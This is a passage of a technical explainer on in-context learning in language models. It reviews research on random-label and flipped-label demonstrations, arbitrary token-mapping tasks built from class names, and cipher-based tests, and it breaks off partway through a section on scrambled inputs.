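# Arbitrary string-to-string mappings as a test of in-context learning

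## In-context learning and what ordinary tasks leave unclear

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task after seeing a few examples of it in the input, without any change to the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) popularized the term. The paper introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and showed that it could translate, answer questions and unscramble words when given a few examples. Researchers still argue about how much the model learns from such examples.

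A language model works on tokens, the units of text it reads and writes; a token is a word or a part of a word. Given some tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a whole text. For a text $w = w_1 \cdots w_N$,

$$p(w) = p(\text{end} \mid w)\prod_{n=1}^{N} p(w_n \mid w_{<n}),$$

where $w_{<n}$ stands for the tokens before the $n$-th. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are simply a great many numbers (175 billion in GPT-3). Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. A model with this training alone is a base model. Developers usually go on to train it on instructions paired with good responses, and the result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind chat assistants.

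Most current language models are transformers, networks built around a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, attention scores the earlier positions by relevance and brings in information from the highest-scoring ones, so a word a thousand tokens back can directly affect the next prediction.

For in-context learning, the prompt (the text a model receives) contains several demonstrations followed by a query. Each demonstration pairs an input with its output, and the query is a final input whose output the model must supply. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, about as many as GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens allowed. The model's weights stay fixed, so it keeps nothing from the demonstrations once the prompt is gone. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to long-term memory loss.

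### Where a right answer can come from

Given the prompt "dog anjing, cat kucing, lion singa, elephant", a good model continues with "gajah", the Indonesian word for elephant. The example comes from Wibisono and Wang's *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning* (NeurIPS 2024).

If a prompt lists "dog", "cat" and "lion" with their Indonesian translations and ends with "elephant", a model may correctly answer "gajah" for any of several reasons. It may have stored this pair in training, because the two words often appear together in word lists and language courses, and now produce "gajah" after "elephant" almost regardless of what comes before. Or the demonstrations may have indicated which task to do. "Elephant" also has a French translation, and many English texts list it after "lion" without translating it, but the three Indonesian words show that the task is translation into Indonesian,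 which the model could already do. A third explanation, that the model learned the relation between inputs and outputs from the prompt, is impossible here because the words for dog, cat and lion don't determine the Indonesian word for elephant. But if the list also began with "elephant gajah", all three explanations would be possible and would predict the same answer, so counting correct answers could not distinguish them.

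The usual names for two of these come from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Task recognition means using the demonstrations only to identify a task already known from training. Task learning means taking the input-output relation itself from the demonstrations. Their formal statement of pure task recognition is an equality:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

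On the left, the model has the demonstrations as pairs. On the right it has the same inputs and the same outputs as two separate heaps. If the two sides are equal, it makes no difference which output went with which input, and one could shuffle the outputs without changing the prediction. Under task learning the pairing matters. (A stored pair gets no category of its own here; it is part of what the model brings along.)

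Pan and colleagues tested the distinction on 16 classification datasets with three families of models. When they gave the demonstrations random labels, so that only recognition could help, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew from 350 million to 175 billion parameters and as demonstrations were added. Accuracy was still well above chance, and even the smallest GPT-3 model, with eight demonstrations, beat random guessing by around 10 points. When they instead replaced each class name consistently with a meaningless symbol, accuracy rose steeply with model size and with the number of demonstrations. They caution that a large model might be matching the new pattern to some concept from its training, in which case "task learning" would be an advanced form of recognition. The two terms describe behaviour and leave the mechanism open, much as Brown and colleagues used "in-context learning"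 without taking a position on whether a model learns a task from scratch or recognises it.

*AudioICL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take sound as input, still uses these terms. It argues that the models' reported successes, such as recognising emotion in speech, are largely consistent with task recognition.

### The random-label experiment

Much of this debate goes back to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. The paper scored each model in two ways, by the probability of the label given the input and by the probability of the input given the label, which is why its abstract refers to "12 models". The 26 datasets covered tasks including sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, with either correct or random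 labels. With random labels, a financial news sentence about rising revenue might be labeled "neutral" instead of the dataset's "positive".

Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Prompts with random labels still generally beat prompts with no demonstrations. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences from news articles lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. When prompts no longer paired inputs with labels, the models did about as badly as with no demonstrations, or worse.

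Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how to format an answer, while the link between a glowing review and the word "positive" comes from training. If learning means capturing the correspondence in the examples, they wrote, then language models "do not learn new tasks at test time", though they allowed that the models do learn on a looser definition. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the same idea in Bayesian terms, treating the prompt as evidence that helps the model locate a concept it already has. Random labels corrupt one part of that evidence and leave the rest intact, whereas an ordinary classifier trained on random labels would have no useful evidence to learn from.

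The way the researchers made the random labels limits what this result shows. They drew each demonstration's label uniformly at random from the available set, regardless of the input and the labels already drawn. Two nearly identical reviews could end up with opposite labels, and in a two-class task about half the labels were right by luck. The prompt therefore contained no fixed mapping to learn, and even a perfect in-context learner would have done best to rely on what it already knew. The experiment shows that models can manage familiar tasks without a mapping in the prompt, but not whether they would use one if it were there.

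One of their side experiments, which used prompts in which every label was wrong, comes closer. In a two-class task, such prompts do follow a fixed mapping, the correct one with the labels swapped, and three of the five classification datasets in this comparison have two classes. Even within this one paper, the answer depended on the model. GPT-J, an open base model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification, while MetaICL, a smaller model specially trained on prompts full of demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit it got from demonstrations.

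Later work found that random labels do more harm than Min and colleagues reported. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the comparison on nine tasks and measured the probability the model gave to the right label, which can drop a long way before the top answer changes. Where correct demonstrations helped, random labels almost always made predictions worse, and for the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, they did so on every task. Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect: they did not measure probabilities, they stopped at 16 demonstrations although the damage grows with more, only one of their models had over 20 billion parameters, and on some tasks the scores were perhaps too close to chance to fall much further.

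They also set a task whose answers no training text could contain. Two of them gave LLaMA-2 their own private messages and asked which of the two had written each one. It did significantly better than chance. It may well have already learned what telling authors apart generally involves, but it can only have learned these two people's habits from the prompt.

The number of classes may also matter. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested three base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on sorting descriptions into dog, cat, bird and fish. Accuracy was 78–92% with balanced, correct labels and 45–73% with random labels, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that random labels barely hurt. Part of the reason for the drop may be that, with four classes, only a quarter of random labels are correct by chance. When all eight demonstrations carried the same wrong label, accuracy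 dropped to zero. The current summary in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), that randomising labels "sometimes has limited effects", seems about right.

### How far co-occurrence goes

The random-label experiment concerns sentences and their classes. For word pairs like elephant and gajah one can ask something more basic: how much of the apparent learning would appear in a model that only keeps track of which words occur together? Wibisono and Wang answered this with a continuous bag-of-words model, a simple design from 2013 that predicts each word of a sentence from the unordered collection of the others. It has no attention and no information about word order. Each word $w$ has a vector $u_w$ for when it is the word to predict and a vector $v_w$ for when it is context, and in a sentence of $I$ words

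$$p(x_i = k \mid \text{other words}) \propto \exp\left(\frac{u_k^\top \sum_{j \neq i} v_{x_j}}{I-1}\right).$$

Roughly, a word scores well if it tended to share sentences with the words now around the gap.

Suppose every training sentence has $S$ words, namely one country with its capital and $S-2$ filler words, and suppose there are $K$ such pairs in all. The prompt shows $\ell$ countries with their capitals and then a new country. Wibisono and Wang prove that, with a squared-error training objective and a very large stock of filler words, the model names the right capital exactly when

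$$2\ell + 1 < \frac{K(S-1)^2}{(S-2)^2}.$$

For ten pairs and eight-word sentences the right-hand side is about 13.6, so six demonstrations are fine and seven are too many. Notice which way this runs. The answer comes from the query, whose usual companion is its capital, and the demonstrations only get in the way; past the limit the model outputs a filler word. What looks like in-context learning here is a stored pair. (The exact result is delicate. With the more usual cross-entropy objective, a model trained on sentences with exactly one pair each failed completely, while mixing in sentences with no pair brought accuracy to nearly 100%.)

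Demonstrations begin to help when a word is paired with two others, as a country is with its capital and its currency. If some training sentences contain two country-capital pairs and others contain two country-currency pairs, capitals co-occur with other capitals, so a prompt full of capitals makes the model more likely to output another capital. This is task recognition, and it also requires only co-occurrence.

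A real language model, LLaMA 2, shows hints of something similar. Wibisono and Wang gave it six country-capital pairs and a seventh country. In every prompt, three of the six countries had a capital that was not their largest city, so the pairs clearly showed capitals rather than largest cities. Accuracy was 96% when the seventh country's capital was also its largest city and 58% when it was not. For US states, the figures were 84% and 69%. Large cities appear more often in text, and their frequency in training seems to have interfered with the model's use of the relation in the prompt.

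Wibisono and Wang acknowledge that this falls well short of showing that transformers work by co-occurrence, and one of their own experiments counts against that idea. They trained a bag-of-words model and a small transformer on the same artificial corpus, in which capitals could appear anywhere in a sentence but each country's three-letter Olympic code always came directly after the country's name. Given five demonstrations, the transformer got 99% of the codes and 7% of the capitals right, while the bag-of-words model got 79% and 65%. The transformer's predictions depended heavily on order. Order also has to matter when the answer depends on where tokens appear in the prompt. Wibisono and Wang prove that a one-layer model without information about position cannot be perfect even at reading three tokens and repeating the first, and in their test such a model scored 30%.

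A familiar pair is a poor test of what a model takes from its prompt, because the model may have learned the association in training. In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) removed the association by choosing an output token at random for each input. They kept each pairing fixed throughout the prompt, then queried an input whose pair had already appeared. For example, "elephant" might be paired with "carpet". Training gives the model no particular reason to expect that pairing, and no familiar task turns "elephant" into "carpet". The model doesn't have to generalise either, because the answer is already in the prompt. Unless it made a lucky guess among the outputs shown, a model that answers "carpet" must have used the pair in the prompt.

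## How an arbitrary mapping task is built and what it found

A pair such as "elephant carpet" is one entry in a function, a rule that gives every input exactly one output. Li and colleagues write the function as

$$g : \Sigma^* \to \Sigma^*,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the model's vocabulary (all the tokens it can read or write) and $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all strings of such tokens. So $g$ takes a string and returns a string.

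Li and colleagues define a task as a distribution over inputs and, for each input $p$, a distribution $\rho(r \mid p)$ over outputs $r$. In translation, $\rho$ would spread its probability over several acceptable sentences. A function $g$ gives each input exactly one output, so $\rho(r \mid p)$ is 1 when $r = g(p)$ and 0 otherwise. They write $\tau_g$ for a task that consists only of $g$, and it is an arbitrary mapping task when the outputs of $g$ are chosen at random.

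### What makes a mapping arbitrary

The word "arbitrary" describes how someone chose the outputs. Take $k$ different inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. For each input, draw one token, with every token equally likely and no draw depending on the inputs or on the other draws. Every possible list of outputs then has the same probability:

$$P\big(g(x_1)=v_1, \ldots, g(x_k)=v_k\big) = \frac{1}{V^k}.$$

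Someone who knows all the pairs but one still has only a 1 in $V$ chance of guessing the missing output. (Li and colleagues specify only that they select each token randomly. Equal probabilities are the natural reading.)

An arbitrary mapping therefore almost never has a description shorter than the list of its pairs. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), which defines a close relative of this task under the name "associative recall", states that storing $k$ such pairs takes at least $k \log_2 V$ bits, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. LLaMA 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each output takes about 15 bits, and a mapping for 14 inputs takes about 210. Some mappings will have a pattern by chance, but this is rare. Fewer than $2^{m+1}$ binary strings have length $m$ or less, so fewer than one mapping in 500 can have a description at least 10 bits shorter than its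 list. By contrast, the description "the Indonesian word for" covers thousands of pairs at once for a model that knows Indonesian.

A randomly drawn function may still not look random. It could map "positive" to "good", for example, which is one reason to test many functions.

Two inputs in an arbitrary mapping can share an output. *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (2025) builds both one-to-one mappings and mappings in which $K$ inputs share each output. It uses random eight-character strings of letters and digits, and its models learn the pairs by changing their weights. Each input has exactly one output in both versions, but only in the one-to-one version can the input be recovered from the output. Li and colleagues need $g$ to be invertible in another part of their paper, where they pass the labels of a familiar classification task through $g$ and define the result with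 the inverse $g^{-1}$. Shared outputs hardly matter in practice, because 14 inputs form 91 pairs that could collide, each with probability 1 in 32,000, so only one or two functions in 500 would have a shared output.

A noisy mapping differs more, because it redraws the output each time an input occurs and so isn't a function. The random labels of Min and colleagues were noisy in this way. Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference in *ICL CIPHERS*. They replaced part of the vocabulary in the input texts of ordinary tasks, such as judging product reviews, with unrelated tokens. In one condition, each replaced token always had the same substitute, so "school" might become "apple" throughout. In the other, every occurrence of "school" got a new random substitute. The same tokens could be replaced in both conditions, and the model could infer as much from the unchanged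 words in one as in the other.

The fixed mapping usually gave better results, though not by much. With 20 demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the fixed mapping and 64.7% under the noisy one. Over four models and four datasets, the difference ranged from −0.5 to +9.5 percentage points and was positive in 13 of 16 cases. On the Amazon reviews it grew from 4.7 points with five demonstrations to 10.1 with fifty, as one would expect if the model was picking up some of the substitutions. (Fang and colleagues call the noisy condition "non-bijective". The name is a little misleading, since a many-to-one function is also non-bijective and yet perfectly consistent.)

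Finally, a mapping can look random but follow a short rule. For example, moving each letter three places down the alphabet turns "dog" into "grj" and "cat" into "fdw", and the same rule gives the output for any other word. Li and colleagues produce something similar by chaining synonyms, which turns "positive" into "tang". A reader who sees only a few pairs may be unable to tell such a mapping from an arbitrary one, so the definition has to refer to how the outputs were chosen.

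### From a classification dataset to a prompt

Li and colleagues use the class names from four text classification datasets as the inputs of the arbitrary mapping and discard the texts. Customer Reviews (CR) contains product reviews and SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews; both have the classes "positive" and "negative". AG News has four news topics: world, sports, business and science. DBpedia, which draws on Wikipedia, has 14 categories: company, transport, player, politics, artist, animal, school, plant, village, book, nature, album, building and film. Each class name is a single token for LLaMA 2.

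To build a function, the researchers assign each class name a fixed output, one token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. They then take 32 labelled examples from the dataset, keep only the class name of each, and write its output next to it. They put a separator between demonstrations and end the prompt with the query, a class name without an output.

A shortened prompt for the AG News names, with seven demonstrations instead of 32, could look like this:

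```
business seven
sports because
world green
sports because
science window
business seven
world green
science
```

The right continuation is "window". The outputs in this example are ordinary words to keep it readable, but a vocabulary like LLaMA 2's also contains many word fragments, punctuation marks and characters from other scripts, so a random draw will often pick one of those.

The guarantee that the queried pair has already appeared matters mainly for DBpedia. With two or four class names, the pair would nearly always appear among 32 demonstrations by chance. DBpedia has 14 names, and if the classes are equally common, 32 random examples leave out 1.3 of them on average. A query about a missing name would have no answer in the prompt. Under the same assumption, each pair appears on average about 16 times with two names, eight times with four, and just over twice with 14.

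To read off the model's answer, Li and colleagues compare the probabilities of the outputs in use and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

$$r^\star = \arg\max_{\tilde r \in R}\; p(\tilde r \mid d, p),$$

where $d$ is the list of demonstrations, $p$ the query and $R$ the set of outputs in use. In the example above, the model is right if it gives "window" a higher probability than "seven", "because" and "green". It doesn't matter if some other token, say a line break, is likelier than all four. This makes the test more lenient than asking the model to write the answer, and it sets the level of blind guessing at one in two, one in four or one in 14.

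Li and colleagues drew 500 functions in this way and tested LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model of its family, on them. A linear regression fitted to the same kind of demonstrations scored 99.9–100%, so the pairs are recoverable.

### Scores on 500 random functions

The scores are F1-macro scores, which run from 0 to 100%. For each class $c$, precision $P_c$ is the share of the model's answers "$c$" that are right, and recall $R_c$ is the share of queries with the true answer $c$ that the model gets right. F1-macro combines the two for each class and averages over the $k$ classes:

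$$\text{F1-macro} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} \frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}.$$

F1-macro penalizes a model more than accuracy does for favoring one class. With two equally common classes, a model that always gives the same answer has an accuracy of 50% but an F1-macro of 33%, because the class it never predicts contributes an F1 of zero to the average.

| Source of the class names | Number of names | Guessing at random | F1-macro (mean ± standard deviation) |
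|---|---|---|---|
| CR and SST-2 | 2 | about 50% | 92.7 ± 15.2 |
| AG News | 4 | about 25% | 93.8 ± 10.8 |
| DBpedia | 14 | about 7% | 59.8 ± 19.7 |

CR and SST-2 share a row because they are the same task without the reviews. In a second table, Li and colleagues give 93.2 ± 13.6 for this row and repeat the other two rows unchanged. They don't explain the discrepancy, but it doesn't matter. An average over 500 functions with a standard deviation of 15 points has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so drawing 500 new functions could easily change the average by half a point.

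The scores in the top two rows are almost equal, although guessing scores much higher with two outputs than with four. As a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the results are roughly 85% for two names, 92% for four and 57% for 14, so more names did not always make the task harder. The low DBpedia score is hard to attribute to the number of names alone, because the prompt stayed at 32 demonstrations and each pair therefore appeared far less often.

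The numbers after the ± are more surprising than the averages. They show how much the score varied between functions, and in principle it should hardly have varied. All 500 functions can be solved by lookup, which means finding the query earlier in the prompt and returning the token paired with it. This procedure works the same way whatever the tokens are. A model that did it perfectly would score 100% on every function. A model that slipped at random on one query in ten would score about 90% on every function, so the spread would still be small.

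The spread probably isn't just noise from testing each function on too few queries. In the same paper's classification experiments, each test set had 256 queries, and each query came with its own sample of demonstrations. If the arbitrary mappings were tested the same way, chance would move a function's score by only two or three points. Synonym functions, such as one that maps "positive" to "happy", used the same class names and the same number of demonstrations, and scored 100.0 ± 0.1 on the two-name task. The prompt's layout alone therefore cannot produce a spread of 15 points, so the tokens that happened to be drawn must have made a difference.

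The mean score was 92.7, with a standard deviation of 15.2. Because no score can exceed 100, most functions must have scores near the top, with a tail of much lower ones. For instance, if the model had scored 100% on 81% of the functions and 61% on the rest, the mean and standard deviation would be almost the same as those reported. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but Li and colleagues have enough perfect scores to show them as a separate group in their plots. "The model scores 93% on arbitrary mappings" is therefore a misleading summary, because the model makes no mistakes on many mappings and does badly on some even though the answer is in the prompt.

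Going from two names to four, the spread shrinks from 15.2 to 10.8, about what averaging over twice as many names would produce if each name succeeded or failed independently ($15.2/\sqrt{2} \approx 10.7$). Under the same assumption, it should shrink further with DBpedia's 14 names, but it is 19.7. Even if every name scored either 0 or 100, the spread of the average could not exceed $50/\sqrt{14} \approx 13.4$ points if the names were independent, so their scores must rise and fall together. This is partly due to the F1 formula, in which a wrong answer lowers the scores of two classes, the one the model missed and the one it named instead. But the result also suggests that a few awkward tokens can spoil a whole mapping, for example if one output is already so probable that the model gives it for many different queries.

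Li and colleagues take the high variance as evidence against the well-known claim that induction heads can copy any abstract pattern, in which case it should not matter which tokens the pattern contains. Induction heads are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The inference seems premature, because scores could vary from function to function even if copying were perfectly general. Suppose copying always raises the right output's probability by the same factor. That will be enough when the candidates start out about equally likely, but too little when a wrong output starts far ahead. The F1-macro scores cannot separate these explanations, because they depend only on which output the model ranked highest.

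### Newer models

These results date from August 2024, and the model tested, LLaMA 2, came out in July 2023. Li and colleagues list as limitations that they tested only one model family and that their results might not hold for larger models such as GPT-4. They tested the arbitrary mappings only on the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2.

Nobody seems to have published a repetition of the 500-function test on a newer model, though several later experiments share some of its parts. The 59.8% on DBpedia is a result for LLaMA-2-70B under one set-up, and it would be unwise to quote it as a limit of language models in general.

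The simplest of the later experiments uses a single pair. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated two tokens $x$ and $y$, ended the prompt with $x$, and checked whether the model predicted $y$. They tested six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, three newer Llama models, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. All reached a peak accuracy of 90–100%, though some needed more repetitions than others. They chose the pairs to range from dissimilar to very similar, as measured by the model's internal representations. With only one pair in the prompt, a model can succeed by continuing the alternation, without matching the query against anything. Still, if even Llama 2 7B can do this, LLaMA-2-70B's trouble with DBpedia probably comes from choosing among several pairs, not from continuing one.

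Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied newer base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3, SmolLM3 and Llama 3.2 families. Their prompts pair sentences with meaningless labels. For example, a complaint about a restaurant might be labelled "bar" and a pleasant evening "foo". Swapping the two labels throughout the prompt reversed the models' preference, shifting the log-probability of one label relative to the other by 4.9 to 7.2 nats (2 nats is a factor of about seven). So these models do learn the pairing from the prompt, and it strongly affects their answers. But the query is a new sentence, and the model must recognise what kind of sentence it is before it can retrieve the label. A failure could come from either step, whereas Li and colleagues' task requires only retrieval.

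For large commercial models, the closest test to an arbitrary mapping task is a letter-matching task from Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*. The model receives a list of letter-digit tokens followed by a token with two letters, as in "a4 b3 c2 d1 fc". It must find the token in the list that starts with the second letter of the last token, so the answer here is "c2". In longer lists, some letters appear several times with different digits, so the list as a whole is not a function, but the letter the model has to look up always appears exactly once. Urrutia and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning and required an immediate one-token answer. Average accuracy over five runs was as follows.

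| Length of the list | GPT 5.4 | GPT 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| 32 | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| 100 | 85% | 66% | 86% |
| 300 | 40% | 50% | 80% |

At 16 items, close to DBpedia's 14 names, all three models score far above LLaMA-2-70B's 59.8%, and each item appears in the list only once or a few times. The comparison is loose, though, because the prompt states the rule in plain English and gives three solved examples, while LLaMA 2 had to infer from the pairs alone that the task was lookup. The outputs are also short, uniform tokens such as "c2" and "k7", none of which is likely to have a much higher prior probability than the others, whereas a random draw from a whole vocabulary can include both a common English word and a Cyrillic fragment.

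Matching by content also stayed much more accurate than counting as lists grew longer. In a companion task, the last token was a number, and the model had to go back that many places in the list. GPT 5.4 did this correctly 98% of the time with 12 items but only 45% with 32, though it still matched letters almost without error at that length.

These three models had already passed a screening test, which required a score of at least 85% on letter lists of length 16. GPT 4.1, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek v4 Pro scored lower. Urrutia and colleagues also excluded Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 because, on longer lists, they wrote out their reasoning instead of giving a single token. So even with the rule spelled out, some models much newer than LLaMA 2 could not reliably look up one item among 16 when they had to answer immediately.

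## Seen and unseen queries: what removing generalisation means

Generalisation here means giving the right output for an input that the prompt has not demonstrated. Most tests of in-context learning require it. For example, a prompt might include sixteen labelled reviews and a seventeenth for the model to label. Li and colleagues deliberately excluded generalisation from their arbitrary mapping task by querying only inputs that the prompt had already paired with an output.

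With a random mapping, there is little choice but to test inputs that already appear in the prompt. Suppose a prompt shows random outputs for "business", "sports" and "world", and the query is "science", which the prompt has not paired with an output. Because each output was drawn independently, the three pairs give no information about the fourth, and no learner can do better than guessing. The query has a right answer only in the sense that whoever built the mapping has recorded one. If a model still scores reliably above chance on such queries, information about the answer has leaked into the test in some other way.

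A useful control is to delete the queried pair from the prompt, leave everything else unchanged, and check that the score drops sharply. How far it should drop depends on how the model guesses. If the scorer compares 14 outputs, blind guessing is right one time in 14. But in a one-to-one mapping, the deleted pair's output is the only one missing from the prompt, so a model that just repeats tokens from the prompt will score zero, and a model that favours the missing output will score 100%. The one-to-one property therefore leaks a little information, because it lets a model find the answer by elimination.

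A larger leak appears in *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* by Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues (2025). They trained a small transformer from scratch on letter-substitution ciphers. For each prompt, they removed the spaces from a stretch of English, encrypted it with a random permutation of the alphabet, and alternated the cipher letters with the originals. The model had to supply each original letter. They compared it with a decoder that only looks up letters it has already seen, and with another that also guesses the most common unused English letter for each new cipher letter. The transformer did slightly better than both, and Korrapati and colleagues conclude that it builds up a representation of the key and applies it to unseen letters.

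The part of the key revealed in the prompt gives no information about the rest, except which letters are already taken. A model can still use patterns in English to guess an unseen letter. The letter "e" makes up about 12% of English text, whereas a random guess among 26 letters is right about 4% of the time. The prompt also shows the earlier original letters, and "e" is a likely guess after "t" and "h" whatever the cipher letter is. The transformer may have beaten a frequency decoder that ignores order by using this context. With uniformly random letters, the transformer stayed close to the simple decoders but needed more examples to reach the same accuracy as on English. Even perfect lookup would need some of those extra examples, because after 20 letters the next letter has already occurred about 68% of the time in English (treating letters as independent draws), but only about 54% of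 the time with uniform letters.

### Four kinds of test

Whether the relation is familiar and whether the query has been seen are separate matters, so there are four combinations.

| | The prompt already shows the query's answer | The query is new |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar relation** | Class names paired with synonyms | Translating a new word; labelling a new review "positive" or "negative" |
| **Novel relation** | Arbitrary mapping task | New reviews with arbitrary labels; text in cipher; strings from an invented language |

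Most benchmarks fall in the top right, where a correct answer gives the least evidence of what the model took from the prompt. The top left provides a baseline for the arbitrary mapping task, even though it looks trivial. When Li and colleagues paired the 14 DBpedia names with synonyms instead of random tokens, LLaMA-2-70B's score rose from 59.8% to 95.8%. The answer was in the prompt both times, so something other than generalisation must account for the difference.

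The tests in the bottom right are solvable because the new relation has some structure: it either builds on a familiar task or follows a short rule. If the relation were completely arbitrary, they could not be solved. Whether a query is new also depends on what one counts as the query. A review may be new even though its class, "positive", has been paired with the same odd label a dozen times. Much of the disagreement between the experiments below comes from differences in how much of the query is new.

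### New labels for old tasks

A response-altered task keeps the reviews and replaces the labels. If $\rho(r \mid p)$ is the probability of label $r$ for text $p$ in the ordinary task, and $g$ is the arbitrary mapping applied to the labels, then

$$\rho_{\text{RA}}(r \mid p) = \rho\big(g^{-1}(r) \mid p\big).$$

A strange label fits the text as well as the ordinary label it stands for. The model has to do the familiar classification and then apply an arbitrary mapping to the result.

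Li and colleagues built such tasks from Customer Reviews, SST-2 and AG News, using words from Lorem Ipsum filler text as labels. LLaMA-2-70B was near chance with few demonstrations but climbed past 80% with more, and on SST-2 and AG News it matched its performance with the ordinary labels. Even the 7-billion-parameter version did well above chance with 32 demonstrations. They argue that this refutes the idea that a model can only select among tasks in its training data, since these tasks are very unlikely to have been there.

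Some of the slow start is inevitable. If AG News's four classes are equally common, 32% of queries will belong to a class that doesn't appear among four random demonstrations, and the model can't know the right label for those queries. The share falls to 10% with eight demonstrations and 1% with sixteen. Part of the early improvement therefore comes from more queries belonging to classes already seen in the prompt.

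The choice of labels was slightly unlucky. "Positive" became "por" and "negative" became "Ne", which share their opening letters, and "science" became "Lab", which is related in meaning. These associations could help a model a little. The near-chance start suggests they didn't help much, but a test meant to exclude prior associations would be better without them. Pan and colleagues had already noticed in 2023 that even the label "0" is more readily associated with "negative", so they drew a new assignment of labels for every prompt to cancel out any such bias.

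They also removed the task description from the prompt, whereas Li and colleagues kept the words "Review" and "Sentiment" around each example. Without the description, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their own accuracy with ordinary labels and prompts. LLaMA-65B improved but didn't catch up. Numbers and letters worked better as labels than symbols such as "@" and "#". Accuracy rose less steeply on natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) than on sentiment, presumably because a model must be able to tell the classes apart before it can rename them.

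At about the same time, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar test with "foo" and "bar" as labels on seven datasets, with 16 demonstrations per class. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when these labels replaced the meaningful ones. On one inference dataset, Google's PaLM performed at about chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters, and well above chance with 540 billion.

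They also tried flipped labels, so that every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt would fall below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with all of them flipped. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest, never went significantly below guessing. Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning the labels "foo" and "bar" (by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest version) but worse at following flipped labels. Untuned PaLM fell to 31% with flipped labels, while none of the tuned versions got below guessing.

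Flipped labels are therefore a harsher test than unrelated ones, since the model must both learn a mapping and override a preference. Kossen and colleagues later found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with the default ones. Task recognition and task learning may also interfere with each other during training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) report in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

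It is debatable how far this shows learning. Fang and colleagues object that the reviews are still readable, so a model can recognise sentiment analysis from the inputs alone and only has to find out what the classes are now called. That seems right as a description of the task, and it narrows the conclusion to the claim that the models learn new names for distinctions they can already draw. But the result still involves more than recognition, because a model can't tell from the reviews alone that "por" is the word for a good one.

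### Old labels for scrambled inputs

The obvious next step is to leave the labels alone and scramble the text. In a prompt-altered task, a function $h$ replaces the input, and the right label is whatever the original text deserved:

$$\rho_{\text{PA}}(r \mid p) = \rho\big(r \mid h^{-1}(p)\big).$$

Li and colleagues replaced everything in the input, including template words such as "Review" and "Sentiment". LLaMA-2-70B then scored near or below chance, and more demonstrations made no difference, even when they filled the model's whole context. To check that the task was learnable, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the same demonstrations. It treated each text as a bag of tokens, ignoring word order, and had no prior knowledge of English, yet it reached an F1-macro of about 50%. Random guessing gets 41%, averaged over two two-class datasets and one four-class dataset.

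They argue that response-altered and prompt-altered tasks are essentially the same task, so a model that ran a general learning procedure on its demonstrations should manage both. As LLaMA 2 manages only one, they reject that theory. (The later discussion of theories takes this up.)

Learning new labels and learning scrambled inputs do not seem to be equivalent tasks. With new labels for AG News, the model has four pairs to find, and a prompt of 32 demonstrations shows each about eight times. With scrambled inputs, every token of the language has a different substitute, and a new query will usually contain some that the prompt never showed, so the model cannot look them up. The regression scored only nine points above guessing, which shows how little the prompts offered. It still beat LLaMA 2. This is evidence that LLaMA 2 was not doing what even a crude linear learner does, but in this experiment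 the best score one could hope for is not far above failure.

A model can score below chance without having learned something backwards. A model that always gives the same label would average about 26% over these three datasets, which is already below 41%.

#### Replacing only part of the text

*ICL Ciphers* seems at first to contradict this. Fang and colleagues also scrambled the inputs, but models usually did better with fixed substitutions, which a reader could in principle undo, than with noisy ones. Two of their datasets are sentiment tasks. In HellaSwag the model picks which of four sentences continues a description, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two nouns fills a blank.

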